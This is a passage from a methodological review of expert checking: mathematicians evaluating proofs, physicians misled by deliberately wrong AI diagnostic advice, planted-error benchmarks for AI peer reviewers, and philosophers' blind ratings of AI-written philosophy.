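In a later set of interviews, Weber and Juan Pablo Mejía-Ramos (2011) found that mathematicians also evaluate a colleague's proof by relying on the authority of others who have read it. A mathematician who wants to understand or use a proof may take its validity for granted because of its author or where it appeared, and check it line by line only when her task is to decide whether it is correct. This deference is reasonable if somebody else has done the checking, but an AI-written argument that no one has reviewed offers no such assurance. Experimenters should therefore tell participating philosophers whether to judge the reasoning or only to say whether they found the argument interesting.

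In *The effect of authority on the persuasiveness of mathematical arguments*, Inglis and Mejía-Ramos (2009) found that both students and research mathematicians sometimes rated an argument as more persuasive when it carried an expert's name. They concluded that the name matters only if the reader is uncertain about the argument. If philosophers behave the same way, a source label should have the most effect on arguments that are neither clearly sound nor clearly broken, and a test made up of obvious fallacies could miss that effect.

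### Flaws that experts dispute

The mathematicians disagreed sharply about the other three proofs. Five of the 12 rejected the second, which the researchers who first used it had presented as the genuine proof in their set. If experimenters had used it as the sound control item, they would have recorded a false alarm rate of 42%. Inglis and Alcock thought the validity of these proofs was open to dispute and declined to mark anyone's answers right or wrong.

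Some objections were about style. One mathematician complained that the second proof had most of the right ingredients in the wrong order. Other objections were about how much an author may leave out. The third proof infers that *n* is a multiple of 3 from the fact that *n* × *n* is. The inference is valid because 3 is prime, but the proof does not give that reason, which is nearly all that needs proving. One reader of the fifth proof was willing to bet that it worked but could not tell which definitions it started from.

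Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013), in *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, asked 109 research mathematicians about a single argument in undergraduate calculus, and the mathematicians again disagreed substantially. Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept the argument. Most of those who had accepted it did not change their verdict after seeing an objection that other mathematicians had raised, which suggests that the disagreement came more from different standards than from some mathematicians overlooking problems.

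Those who rejected the argument were also more confident than those who accepted it. A reader who rejects a proof can usually point to a particular step, but one who accepts it can only say that she found nothing wrong.

Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, asked 94 mathematicians about five arguments and found strong agreement on typical proofs that used standard methods. The mathematicians disagreed about a visual argument and a computer-assisted one, but they regarded both as unusual and knew that colleagues might see them differently.

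Philosophical arguments seldom use methods as standardised as those of an ordinary proof, and they nearly always leave some premises unstated. Philosophers may disagree about whether a missing premise is a fatal gap or something any reader can supply. If a reviewer noticed the gap but thought it harmless, her approval would look like a missed error even though she had checked the step.

A flaw can also be too subtle for readers to notice. In one item that Weisberg and colleagues used in 2015, about the difference between seeing and imagining objects, the good and bad explanations differed by only a few words. About twice as many people called the two equal as for the other items, and some remarked that both meant the same thing. Väth and colleagues found that ratings varied about as much between items as between good and bad explanations, and recommended checking such materials more thoroughly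 before use.

Hopkins and colleagues had experts in each science confirm that the bad explanations explained nothing. One or two experts would not be enough for philosophical arguments, because five out of 12 of their colleagues might defend a step that those experts consider flawed. Experimenters need to show the step to a larger group beforehand and keep only the items that nearly everyone agrees are flawed, though this will tend to favour the more obvious flaws.

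## Physicians given deliberately wrong advice by an AI system

Doctors can usually agree on the diagnosis in a well-chosen case, so researchers can give them wrong advice on purpose and see who follows it. Psychologists call it automation bias when people follow a machine's advice without checking it enough. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI and diagnosis, traces the idea to studies of aviation. Several teams have since looked for automation bias in medicine by planting errors in an AI system's advice.

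### Trained doctors and altered recommendations

For *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, that included training in how to evaluate LLM output critically. The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult their usual reference sources and recommendations from ChatGPT-4o.

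A computer assigned 22 doctors to each of two groups. One group received ChatGPT's six recommendations unaltered, while the other received six recommendations with errors that the researchers had inserted into three of them. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, the researchers wanted the errors to be subtle but clinically significant, and such that a trained doctor should be able to identify them, and they shuffled the cases so that nobody could spot a pattern.

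The scoring plan in AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025) rewarded reasoning as well as the final answer. It gave doctors points for naming up to three plausible diagnoses, listing findings that supported or counted against each, picking the best one and proposing sensible next steps. Three physicians marked the answers without knowing which group each came from.

| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
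|---|---|---|---|
| **Reasoning score** | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| **Correct top diagnosis** | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages cover all six cases, but the advice contained errors in only three. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the loss on the cases with errors was about twice the average loss, or about 28 points on the reasoning score. Some doctors also never looked at the advice. NEJM Clinician, which summarises research for doctors, reports that about 70% consulted ChatGPT.

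The course did not fully protect these doctors from the wrong advice. As Sánchez points out, the trial can't show whether it helped, because every participant had taken it. Untrained doctors might have done even worse.

The trial also had no group working without AI. The 14-point gap therefore combines the harm done by wrong advice with the loss of help from correct advice. If a doctor could not have diagnosed a case alone and got it wrong after ChatGPT gave wrong advice, her error adds to the gap even though the advice did not mislead her.

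### Mammograms with false suggestions

An earlier experiment compared how the same people responded to right and wrong advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI system that did not exist. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the remaining 40 were wrong.

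| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Lowest possible weight of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Inexperienced** | 79.7% | 19.8% | 1.0 |
| **Moderately experienced** | 81.3% | 24.8% | 1.1 |
| **Very experienced** | 82.3% | 45.5% | 1.5 |

The last column gives the approval ratio for these readers, which is how often they agreed with right suggestions divided by the most often they could have agreed with wrong ones. The error rate sets that upper limit because anyone who agrees with a wrong suggestion rates the image wrongly. The true ratios are higher if some of the errors were the readers' own. But an inexperienced radiologist's agreement may have been almost worthless as a second opinion.

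Sánchez cautions that an error rate of 12 in 40 is far higher than that of systems in clinical use, and that no patient depended on these readings. Rarer errors would do less damage in total, but each might be harder to catch, just as tools in the luggage images were harder to spot when they were rare.

### Three causes of a wrong answer

A doctor who reads a wrong recommendation and gives the same wrong diagnosis might have made that mistake without the advice. Or she may have accepted the advice without checking it. Or she may have checked it, found the reasons convincing and abandoned her own correct view.

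A reminder to check would help only in the second case, the only one in which the physician defers. In the first she needs to know more medicine, and in the third she needs to be better at testing reasons that sound good. She has not verified the diagnosis in the third case either, since she approved a wrong one.

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in artery walls) in 20 sets of brain scans, with and without an AI system's marks. Some of the marks were false, placed on harmless features. In 30 readings of the scans with false marks, inexperienced readers found something suspicious 11 times when the marks were hidden and 23 times when they were shown.

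Nearly half of those 23 suspicious readings would probably have happened without the false marks, which account for the other 12. The number of suspicious readings rose from 12 to 16 among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 11 among very experienced readers. There were only nine readers, so one unusually careful person could account for much of the difference between the groups.

Telling the second cause from the third requires evidence of what the doctor did. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study of ten British breast-screening readers. The readers' median detection rate for cancers that the AI missed fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Their gaze changed only when the AI prompts were wrong, which suggests that the prompts affected how they searched the image as well as what they concluded from it.

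In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents explained why they had changed a mammogram rating after seeing AI output. Their answers were split fairly evenly among having overlooked a finding that the AI system highlighted, trusting the system more than their own first judgement, and other or unclear reasons. When they had changed only their confidence in a rating, the main reason was trust in the system. Such self-reports can be unreliable, since people have defended moral views they had never expressed.

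### Doctors who answered first

If physicians answer before they see the advice, experimenters know who already had the right answer. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered medical questions alone and then with an LLM's help. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But when the LLM was wrong, physicians who had first answered correctly kept their answer only 64.6% of the time (95% confidence interval 51% to 78%).

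Citations were linked to a large difference in how physicians responded.

| | No supporting citation | Supporting citation |
|---|---|---|
| **Physician wrong, LLM right: adopted the right answer** | 34% | 77% |
| **Physician right, LLM wrong: gave up the right answer** | 8% | 65% |

When the LLM's advice came without a supporting citation, physicians were about four times as likely to accept a correction as to give up a right answer for the LLM's wrong one. When the advice included a citation, they were only 1.2 times as likely. The citations may not have caused this difference, because they were not assigned at random and wrong answers that have a source may be more plausible to begin with. Some physicians may also have read the source and been persuaded by it, so accepting wrong advice doesn't necessarily mean they failed to check it.

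In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 153 primary care physicians to diagnose skin conditions from photographs. They found that wrong AI suggestions had almost no effect on the physicians' accuracy.

This looks like a floor effect. Without AI, the physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, so they had little accuracy to lose. A physician could have replaced her own wrong diagnosis with the AI system's wrong one without changing her score. Even with AI, their first choice was right only about a third of the time, although the system was right in roughly four cases out of five. They may therefore have resisted wrong advice because they ignored much of the system's advice, whether right or wrong.

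The low scores also affect the study's measure of deference. Xu and colleagues called participants deferential if they were never right when the AI system was wrong. A physician of average skill who ignored the system and saw two or three cases where it was wrong would meet that definition about 70% to 80% of the time. The finding that deferential physicians had been less accurate to begin with therefore results partly from the definition.

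Their comparison of physicians with 320 medical students on the same task is better evidence that expertise helps, because the students relied more on the AI system whether it was right or wrong. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* also suggests that expertise helps. Among 20 radiology residents judging simulated cases, those with more training had about a tenth of the odds of showing automation bias, but the size of the effect is very uncertain because the sample was so small.

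### Warnings, explanations and committing first

There is little evidence that warnings work. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for ultrasound specialists, cites research on chest X-rays in which clinicians followed an AI system's wrong advice even after being told the system was unreliable. Physicians' own doubts about a system may not help either. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, an AI system wrongly classified some patients as highly sensitive to a drug. Most physicians gave those patients more doses and judged the drug more effective for them, regardless of the physicians' attitudes to AI or how reliable they thought the system was. If philosophers are similar, asking them beforehand about their attitudes to AI may not predict who will defer to it.

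Explaining the AI's advice has had mixed results. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on AI second opinions, describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate and visual explanations did not remove the harm. In a separate experiment by Xu and colleagues, 623 laypeople tried to tell melanomas from harmless moles. AI predictions with written explanations from an LLM raised their accuracy by 13.4 points when the AI system was right and lowered it by 21.1 points when it was wrong. Predictions without explanations raised accuracy by 8.6 points when right and lowered it by 14.6 points when wrong.

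Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases either without AI or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output. They planted no errors but left GPT-4's own mistakes in place. The ranges below depend on whether GPT-4's explanation was correct.

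| GPT-4's output | Radiologists followed a right diagnosis | Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| **Diagnosis with little or no explanation** | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| **Five ranked possibilities** | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| **Step-by-step reasoning** | 91–94% | 30% |

Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without AI, and the other two AI groups showed no clear gain. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists catch GPT-4's errors. The figures support this only in comparison with the ranked list, because radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with step-by-step reasoning as with little or no explanation. GPT-4 was also right slightly more often when it reasoned step by step, in 80% of cases rather than 75%.

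The rates for wrong diagnoses come from only four to seven cases per format, and the cases were not always the same across formats. Some of the agreement may also be coincidence, since a case GPT-4 got wrong may be one the radiologists would have gotten wrong without seeing its answer.

There is little evidence for the popular proposal to make doctors commit to an answer before they see the AI's advice. Xu and colleagues had some physicians diagnose each case first and showed others the AI suggestion first. Among those who received LLM explanations, the share of deferential physicians was 19 percentage points higher when the AI suggestion came first, but that measure also counts doctors who ignore the system. Final accuracy did not differ significantly between the two orders. In *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a Columbia DBMI article marking the study's August 2026 publication in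 *Nature Medicine*, Xu nevertheless describes the effect of seeing AI advice first as a form of automation bias.

The 46 physicians abandoned about a third of their right answers even though they had committed to an answer before seeing the advice. Committing first may also make good advice less helpful. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which suggestions improved diagnoses when doctors received them before forming a hypothesis but barely helped afterwards. But a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* summarises, found that AI improved diagnosis both as a first and as a second opinion. Even if committing first doesn't protect experts from wrong advice, a first answer is useful to an experimenter because it shows what the expert thought before seeing the advice.

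### A diagnosis and an argument

The doctors in these trials had little time and often little to read. Qazi and colleagues allowed an average of twelve and a half minutes per case, and GPT-4's plainest outputs in the radiology experiment were about 63 words long. A philosopher can spend an hour on an argument that sets out all its reasoning, so she should be less likely to skip checking it, although the checking is harder.

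*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites evidence that people defer more to an AI system when its output is harder to check. Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025), in *Plausibility as Failure*, similarly observed that people evaluating chatbot answers relied more on surface features as the tasks became denser. But their scoring method changed along with the tasks, so density may not be the reason.

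Because a full argument also gives readers more to be persuaded by, philosophers who endorse a flawed one are more likely than hurried doctors to have checked it and found it convincing. Telling them to read more carefully might help little.

A doctor can also set aside the AI system's advice and work from the patient's symptoms, but a philosopher judging an argument has no separate case to examine. Philosophy therefore has no exact equivalent of a group without advice. The nearest equivalent is a group that reads flawed human-written controls, and its members may miss just as many errors. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI system or a human expert. Surgical reviewers, however, were more generous to a paper with famous names on it.

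Medical trials mostly score the diagnosis rather than the reasoning behind it. When GPT-4 reasoned step by step to a correct diagnosis, radiologists followed it 90.8% of the time if the explanation was correct and 94.0% of the time if it was not. They had no reason to reject a correct diagnosis because of a bad explanation, and many may have reached it on their own from the scans. But a philosopher who endorses an argument is vouching for its reasoning. If she endorsed a broken argument for a conclusion she already believed, she would still be marked right on a test that scored only her view of the conclusion.

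## Planted errors in tests of AI reviewers

Researchers test AI systems that review research papers by planting errors in the papers and counting how many each system reports. This measures checking more directly than the medical trials did, and it has become a standard method as conferences and journals start to use such systems. The AI conference AAAI tried one on all 22,977 papers submitted to its main track for 2026, according to *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026).

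AI reviewers are easy to experiment on. Researchers don't need their consent, and an AI reviewer can judge a flawed paper and the same paper without the flaw, with no memory of one while reading the other. If the planted errors turn out to be poorly designed, researchers can replace them and repeat the test for a few dollars. They have therefore learned more about how to make good planted errors from these tests than from the experiments on people.

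### One hundred errors in ten papers

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) listed 62 types of error in experimental psychology, such as statistical mistakes and unjustified causal claims. Litvak then worked with the AI model Claude to plant ten errors in each of ten open-access papers.

AI models found the first set of errors so reliably that the test could not distinguish good systems from poor ones, the reverse of the floor effect in the surgical experiment. Litvak replaced them with subtler errors, some made by deleting text instead of adding a mistake. One paper lost a statistical step that its method requires, and another lost the sentence explaining how the authors calculated their main measure.

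The table gives the results for six of the eleven systems. Refine.ink and Reviewer3 are commercial reviewing services, and the others are general-purpose models.

| System | Errors caught, out of 100 | Comments on the ten papers |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.5, high reasoning** | 71 | 512 |
| **GPT-5.5, no reasoning** | 66 | 704 |
| **Refine.ink** | 57 | 305 |
| **Claude Opus 4.8** | 52 | 227 |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 42 | 203 |
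| **Reviewer3** | 30 | 125 |

Together the systems caught 93 errors, so they often missed different ones. The seven they all missed were omissions. Litvak ran these tests between March and June 2026, and AI companies have released stronger models since then, so the individual scores matter less than the pattern.

Litvak did not measure false alarms. Systems that wrote more comments tended to catch more errors, and GPT-5.5 without extended reasoning wrote 704 comments and caught 66 of the planted errors. Nobody has checked whether the other comments identify real faults in the original papers or are nonsense, so a high score could partly reflect a readiness to object to everything. Litvak also used an AI model to match comments to planted errors and did not check all 100 errors by hand, so a few may not be errors.

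### Making the errors fair

In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted errors in papers from eight fields, ranging from econometrics to genomics. Their best system caught 71.6% of the errors, almost the same as Litvak's best, and six models together caught 83.3%. A detection rate depends on the errors as much as on the reviewer, so the two top scores are close partly by coincidence. Litvak had discarded an easier set on which the same models scored much higher.

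Nguyen and colleagues had one AI model write the errors and another remove any that looked like typing mistakes or did no harm. They then examined 40 of the remaining errors themselves and judged 33 to be valid, two not to be errors, and five ambiguous. If the rest are similar, even a perfect reviewer might report only 82.5% to 95% of them. But the test may also overstate how well AI reviewers perform, since an AI model may write the kind of errors that they notice easily.

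Experimenters also have to leave readers a way to find each error. If they change a number everywhere it appears in a paper, nobody can tell that it is wrong. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, planted 145 errors and confirmed that something else in the paper still contradicted each one. For example, an abstract might claim a 2.5-fold speed-up while the results reported 2.25. Two older AI models caught 12.1% of these errors, or 22.2% when given a one-sentence instruction to cross-check.

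Alharbi also varied the authors' institutions. Prestigious institutions changed neither the models' detection rate nor their scores, whereas famous names had made surgical reviewers more generous. A floor effect could have hidden a drop in detection, but the scores averaged a little over 7 out of 10, so they had room to rise or fall.

Dycke and Gurevych's *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2026) provides the material closest to what a test of philosophers would need. According to *ProReviewer* (2026), which reuses this material, it contains 138 papers, each in its original version and in three altered versions with one logical error apiece. The originals serve as sound versions for comparison, and because each altered version has only one planted error, a reviewer cannot reject it for a different planted flaw. Newer models may do better than the title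 suggests, since the best system that Nguyen and colleagues tested caught 70% of their planted reasoning errors, though these were different errors.

*Beyond Imitation* (2026) points out that an AI reviewer can't find an artificial error by searching online. But the reviewer might find the original paper and compare the two versions. Some of the *BMJ*'s reviewers traced test papers to their published sources, so unpublished texts are safer.

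### Subtle errors, blatant errors and unaltered papers

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, varied how obvious the errors were. They took 15 recent papers in astrophysics and 15 in machine learning and made four copies of each, one unaltered and three with about four errors apiece. A subtle mathematical error might be a wrong sign on a minor term, and a blatant one an equation whose units could not match. Including errors at three levels of obviousness makes a test less likely to be too hard or too easy for every reviewer.

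The best system caught 70.6% of the errors in astrophysics, and another caught 81.1% in machine learning. The three strongest systems caught between 57% and 73% of the subtle errors, while the weakest missed nearly all of the blatant ones.

Most systems had a false-positive rate below 10%. Unlike the false alarm rate used so far, this is the share of a system's complaints about unaltered papers that were clearly wrong, according to a panel of AI models and some automatic checks. Skepthical, the team's own system, made 106 complaints about the 15 unaltered astrophysics papers, about seven per paper, and only 2.8% were clearly wrong. If even a fraction of the others were right, many of the unaltered papers had real flaws, and a reviewer who called all 15 flawed might have been correct about every one.

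Zubeldia and colleagues also had a fuller record of how a system worked than experimenters usually have for a human reviewer. When they simply asked Claude Code, an AI agent that can run programs, for a referee report, it read the paper, ran no calculations and caught 28.8% of the astrophysics errors. With detailed instructions, it wrote and ran 21 scripts and caught 61.0%. It had access to the cited papers but never opened one.

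In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) separately measured their GPT-5-based checker's precision (the share of its reported mistakes that are real) and its detection rate (the share of planted errors it catches). To measure precision, they examined 316 mistakes the checker had reported in 60 published AI papers and confirmed 263, or 83.2%. To measure the detection rate, they planted 90 errors in copies of five of their own papers, and the checker caught 60.0%. Because they had built the checker themselves, an independent panel might have confirmed fewer of the reported mistakes.

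### Why omissions are hard

In one of Litvak's papers, the missing text included a statement that the authors had reported all their measures and all the data they had excluded. Without that statement, a reader can't rule out that they tried many analyses and reported only those that worked. A careful reviewer would ask about this, but no AI system did.

An omission leaves no false sentence for a reviewer to examine. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) had AI judges compare medical notes with transcripts of the consultations. When the researchers had added or altered information, the judges scored the flawed note lower than the version without the flaw in 79% to 94% of pairs, depending on the judge's design. When the researchers had removed a fact, the judges did so in 50% to 63% of pairs, and guessing would give 50%.

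*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) describes a similar weakness in models that checked lists of acceptable answers. The most capable model detected wrongly added items at a rate well above its false alarm rate, but it detected missing items at a rate indistinguishable from its false alarm rate. More capable models were more willing to suggest additions but no better at identifying what was missing.

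Fox and colleagues got better results by having the AI model list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. The better of their two versions caught 36.9% of the flawed notes and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the sound ones.

Removing every trace of a fact is difficult too. Of 126 attempts, 71 passed the team's checks. Most of the others failed because the fact still appeared elsewhere or the note no longer read naturally. Similarly, a premise deleted from a philosophical argument might still appear in a later example.

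### Criticisms that no planted error can test

Planted errors show whether a reviewer finds definite mistakes, which is only part of reviewing. Kim and colleagues collected 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, made by the journals' own reviewers and three AI systems. Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours judging whether each criticism was correct, mattered and came with enough evidence from the reviewer.

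On average, 60.0% of GPT-5.2's criticisms of a paper met all three standards, compared with 48.2% of those from the paper's best human reviewer. GPT-5.2's criticisms were less often correct (86.2% compared with 92.3%), but its correct ones were more often important. The AI systems could make at most five criticisms per paper, which may have kept out their weaker ones.

The scientists' most common complaint was that AI reviewers did not know what was normal in a field. For example, GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper for leaving out details needed to reproduce its analysis. The details were missing, but physicists at CERN normally keep them internal. A planted-error test would not penalise a reviewer for this kind of accurate but irrelevant criticism. In another 37 comments, the scientists pointed out that an AI reviewer had said something was missing when it was in the paper.

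When two scientists rated the same criticism, they agreed 85.8% of the time on whether it was correct, but only 59.9% of the time on how significant it was. Philosophers might agree even less about whether an objection matters.

### Estimating natural errors from planted ones

Planted errors can also help to estimate how many natural errors reviewers have missed. The method comes from software testing, and *Software Testing Models Against Information Security Requirements* (2013) calls it the Mills model, after the computer scientist Harlan Mills. It resembles the way biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by releasing some marked ones and seeing what share of them anglers catch:

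estimated natural errors = natural errors found × planted errors ÷ planted errors found

Suppose reviewers find 4 of 10 planted errors and 6 natural ones. If they caught the same 40% of natural errors, there were 6 ÷ 0.4 = 15 natural errors, and 9 are still undiscovered.

With only ten planted errors, the estimate is very rough. The true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 74%, which would put the total number of natural errors between about 8 and 49. If two of the six reported natural errors are false alarms, the estimate falls from 15 to 10.

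Bianchi and colleagues' checker reported an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper in 2,500 published AI papers. If 83.2% of those were real and the checker found 60% of the real mistakes, the average paper contained about 6.5 real mistakes (4.66 × 0.832 ÷ 0.60).

These calculations assume that planted and natural errors are equally hard to find. *Fault-Based Testing* (2007), a textbook chapter on software, compares planted errors to chub and natural ones to trout. Biologists can estimate how many chub are in a lake by marking chub, but this works for trout only if trout are as easy to catch as chub.

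In *An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique*, experimenters planted single errors in 17 programs that all did the same job. Both planted and natural errors ranged from easy to very hard to find, which gives some support for treating the two kinds alike. But errors of the same type varied widely in difficulty, and a planted error occasionally corrected a natural one. A 2005 comparison by Andrews found that errors planted by hand seemed harder to detect than real ones, while simple mechanical changes to a program resembled real errors.

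In published papers, natural errors are probably harder to catch than planted ones, since they have already survived review. If reviewers catch 40% of planted errors but only 20% of natural ones, and they find six natural errors, there were about 30 in total, twice the Mills estimate of 15.

Litvak suggests making the correction separately for each type of error. If AI systems catch 10% of the planted errors of some type, there are probably ten times as many natural errors of that type as they find. This would allow for differences between types, but it fails for omissions that no system catches, because the formula then divides zero by zero.

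### Reviewers who paste the text into an AI system

Two decades ago, when Schroter and colleagues counted the errors that *BMJ* reviewers reported, they could safely assume that a person had found each one. Researchers can no longer assume this, because a philosopher can paste an argument into an AI system, copy its objection into her report and get credit for detecting a flaw in a text she has not read.

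In a survey of about 1,600 researchers, over half had used AI for peer review, though not necessarily to find errors (NISO, *New Report Highlights Growth in Use of AI by Peer Reviewers*, 2026). Pangram Labs estimated that AI systems entirely wrote about 21% of the 75,800 reviews for the 2026 ICLR conference (Naddaf, *Nature*).

Asking reviewers to promise not to use AI does not stop all of them from using it. ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) reports that the conference rejected 497 papers because 398 reviewers linked to them had broken AI-use rules they had explicitly accepted.

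Suppose philosophers catch 30% of planted errors by their own reading, an AI system catches 70%, and a quarter of the philosophers rely on it entirely. The group would catch 40%, and experimenters would overestimate how well philosophers check arguments themselves. Delegation could also distort a comparison of source labels. If philosophers use AI more often when they believe an AI wrote the argument, their detection rate could rise under that label even though they were checking less themselves.

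An approval based on an AI system's check can still be some evidence that an argument is sound. But anyone could get that evidence without the philosopher, and Litvak paid only about 30 cents a paper for GPT-5.5. The check is weaker evidence if similar models wrote and reviewed the argument, since they may miss the same errors. Kim and colleagues found that two criticisms of the same paper made the same point in 20.9% of pairs from two different AI reviewers, compared with 3.4% of pairs from two human reviewers.

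Reviewers might find it harder to outsource the detection of omissions to AI, though this is an inference that none of these experiments tested. AI reviewers are poor at noticing missing material, but people may not be. Fox and colleagues cite a planted-error study in which physicians caught omissions about as often as other errors. If philosophers are similar, one who reports a missing premise is more likely to have found the flaw herself than one who reports a contradiction.

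There are reasons to doubt this. Deleting a premise can leave a visible gap before the conclusion, which an AI system may notice more easily than a missing disclosure in a psychology paper. A philosopher could also ask the system to list every premise the conclusion needs and look for each one, much as Fox and colleagues did with medical facts. Experimenters would also need sound versions of the same arguments, to check whether the system reports missing premises in every argument.

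## Philosophers judging AI-written philosophy, 2023 to 2026

Philosophers have tried to identify AI-written answers, scored them without knowing who wrote them and, at one journal, knowingly published an article that an AI system had mostly written. Nobody planted a known flaw in any of these texts beforehand, so the verdicts show which texts philosophers preferred or recognised, but mostly not whether anyone checked the reasoning.

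### Picking out Daniel Dennett

For *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023), Eric Schwitzgebel, David Schwitzgebel and Anna Strasser further trained GPT-3, an early language model, on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. They asked Dennett and the model the same ten philosophical questions and kept the model's first four answers to each. Readers then tried to pick out Dennett's answer from the five. The 25 experts on Dennett's work succeeded 51% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing and the 80% the researchers had predicted. On two questions, experts chose one of the model's answers more often than Dennett's.

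*From Text to Discovery* (2026), a review of language models in research, treats such results as evidence that these models can convincingly replicate philosophical reasoning, particularly for non-specialists. The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, because the experts only had to say who wrote an answer. An expert could succeed by recognising Dennett's turns of phrase without following his argument, or fail because she checked all five answers and thought one of the model's was the best argued.

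The result is still a reason for caution about hiding the source of a text. The experts were often fooled but did far better than chance, so researchers who remove an author's name can't assume either that readers know the source or that they don't.

### Verdicts that move with order and wording

Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman had already found that philosophers' moral judgments can change for reasons unrelated to argument. In studies published in 2012 and 2015, they gave professional philosophers puzzles such as the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone sacrifices one. They varied the order of the cases and, in the later study, also whether the wording emphasised lives saved or lives lost. Both changes shifted the philosophers' judgments, about as much as those of academics in other fields. Neither a forced pause for reflection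 nor expertise on the issue reduced the shift.

Judging a case is different from checking an inference, so these studies do not show that philosophers miss faulty steps in an argument. But many philosophical arguments use a judgment about a case as a premise. A reader could check every inference correctly, defer to nobody, and still accept such an argument partly because of the case she read before it.

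### Three years of blind ratings

The longest study of philosophers rating AI-written answers, *Can Intelligent User Interfaces Engage in Philosophical Discussions?* (Meng, Ye and colleagues, 2025), ran from 2023 to 2025. Its 16 participants were Chinese-speaking scholars and students of philosophy. Each year they wrote questions that they thought would best separate human answers from AI ones. A second group of 11 philosophy professors answered one question each, and a language model answered all the questions. The 16 participants then scored the anonymised answers from 1 to 5 on six qualities, using a scheme they had designed together.

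| Year | Model | Average score, AI answers | Average score, professors' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2023** | GPT-3.5 | 2.85 | 3.45 |
| **2024** | GPT-4 | 3.75 | 3.82 |
| **2025** | GPT-4.5 | 4.35 | 3.91 |

By 2025 the AI answers scored higher on all six qualities. The lead was widest for coherence (4.7 against 4.0) and narrowest for originality (3.8 against 3.6), with rigour of argument in between (4.4 against 3.9). Yet in interviews over the same period, the participants went from dismissing AI to using it as a tool, and then to arguing on principle that it could not really philosophise. One complained in 2025 that AI answers never question the framework they are given.

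Meng and colleagues report average scores without a test of statistical significance. Their text implies that 12 raters were left in the final year, but their list of participants shows 14. Of the original 16 raters, only four were professors and three were undergraduates, so this was largely a study of students and recent graduates marking professors' work. The two averages may not cover the same questions, since each professor answered just one.

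The professors' average also rose by 0.46 points in two years, although the same 11 people wrote the answers. Perhaps they improved, or the later questions suited them better, or the raters became more generous. The last two could also explain part of the 1.5-point rise in the AI scores, but not why AI overtook the professors.

A later version of the study appeared in the proceedings of a 2026 workshop, with four authors instead of eight, one of them new. Weinberg (2026), in *A Failure of Expectation Calibration*, reports the same sample of 16. The passages he quotes make a more limited claim about the ratings than the preprint, which concluded that the AI system's performance decisively surpassed that of the human experts. The workshop version says that participants attributed to AI kinds of originality usually associated with human philosophers. It also says that participants' beliefs about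 AI had not kept up with the scores they were giving it, which the researchers call a failure of expectation calibration.

Weinberg, who runs the philosophy news site Daily Nous, suggests that the participants may have defensively changed their standards. The researchers offer a kinder explanation, that the study made participants think harder about which parts of philosophy are irreducibly human. Weinberg suspects that both explanations are partly true.

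### Two raters who give the same score

The diagnosis of a calibration failure depends on the blind scores measuring quality, which they do only if the raters checked the reasoning. Suppose two raters read one of the 2025 answers. The first tests each inference, finds no mistake and gives the answer 4 for rigour. The second tests nothing but also gives it 4, because the structure is clear and each "therefore" comes where she expects it. Both then give 3 to a professor's answer that is harder to follow, the first because she found a gap and the second because reading it was hard work.

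If the participants resembled the first rater, their scores are good evidence about AI and they should have revised their doubts. If they resembled the second, their doubts may have been right and their scores wrong. Higher ratings for AI text are equally likely in both cases, so they can't show which rater the participants resembled.

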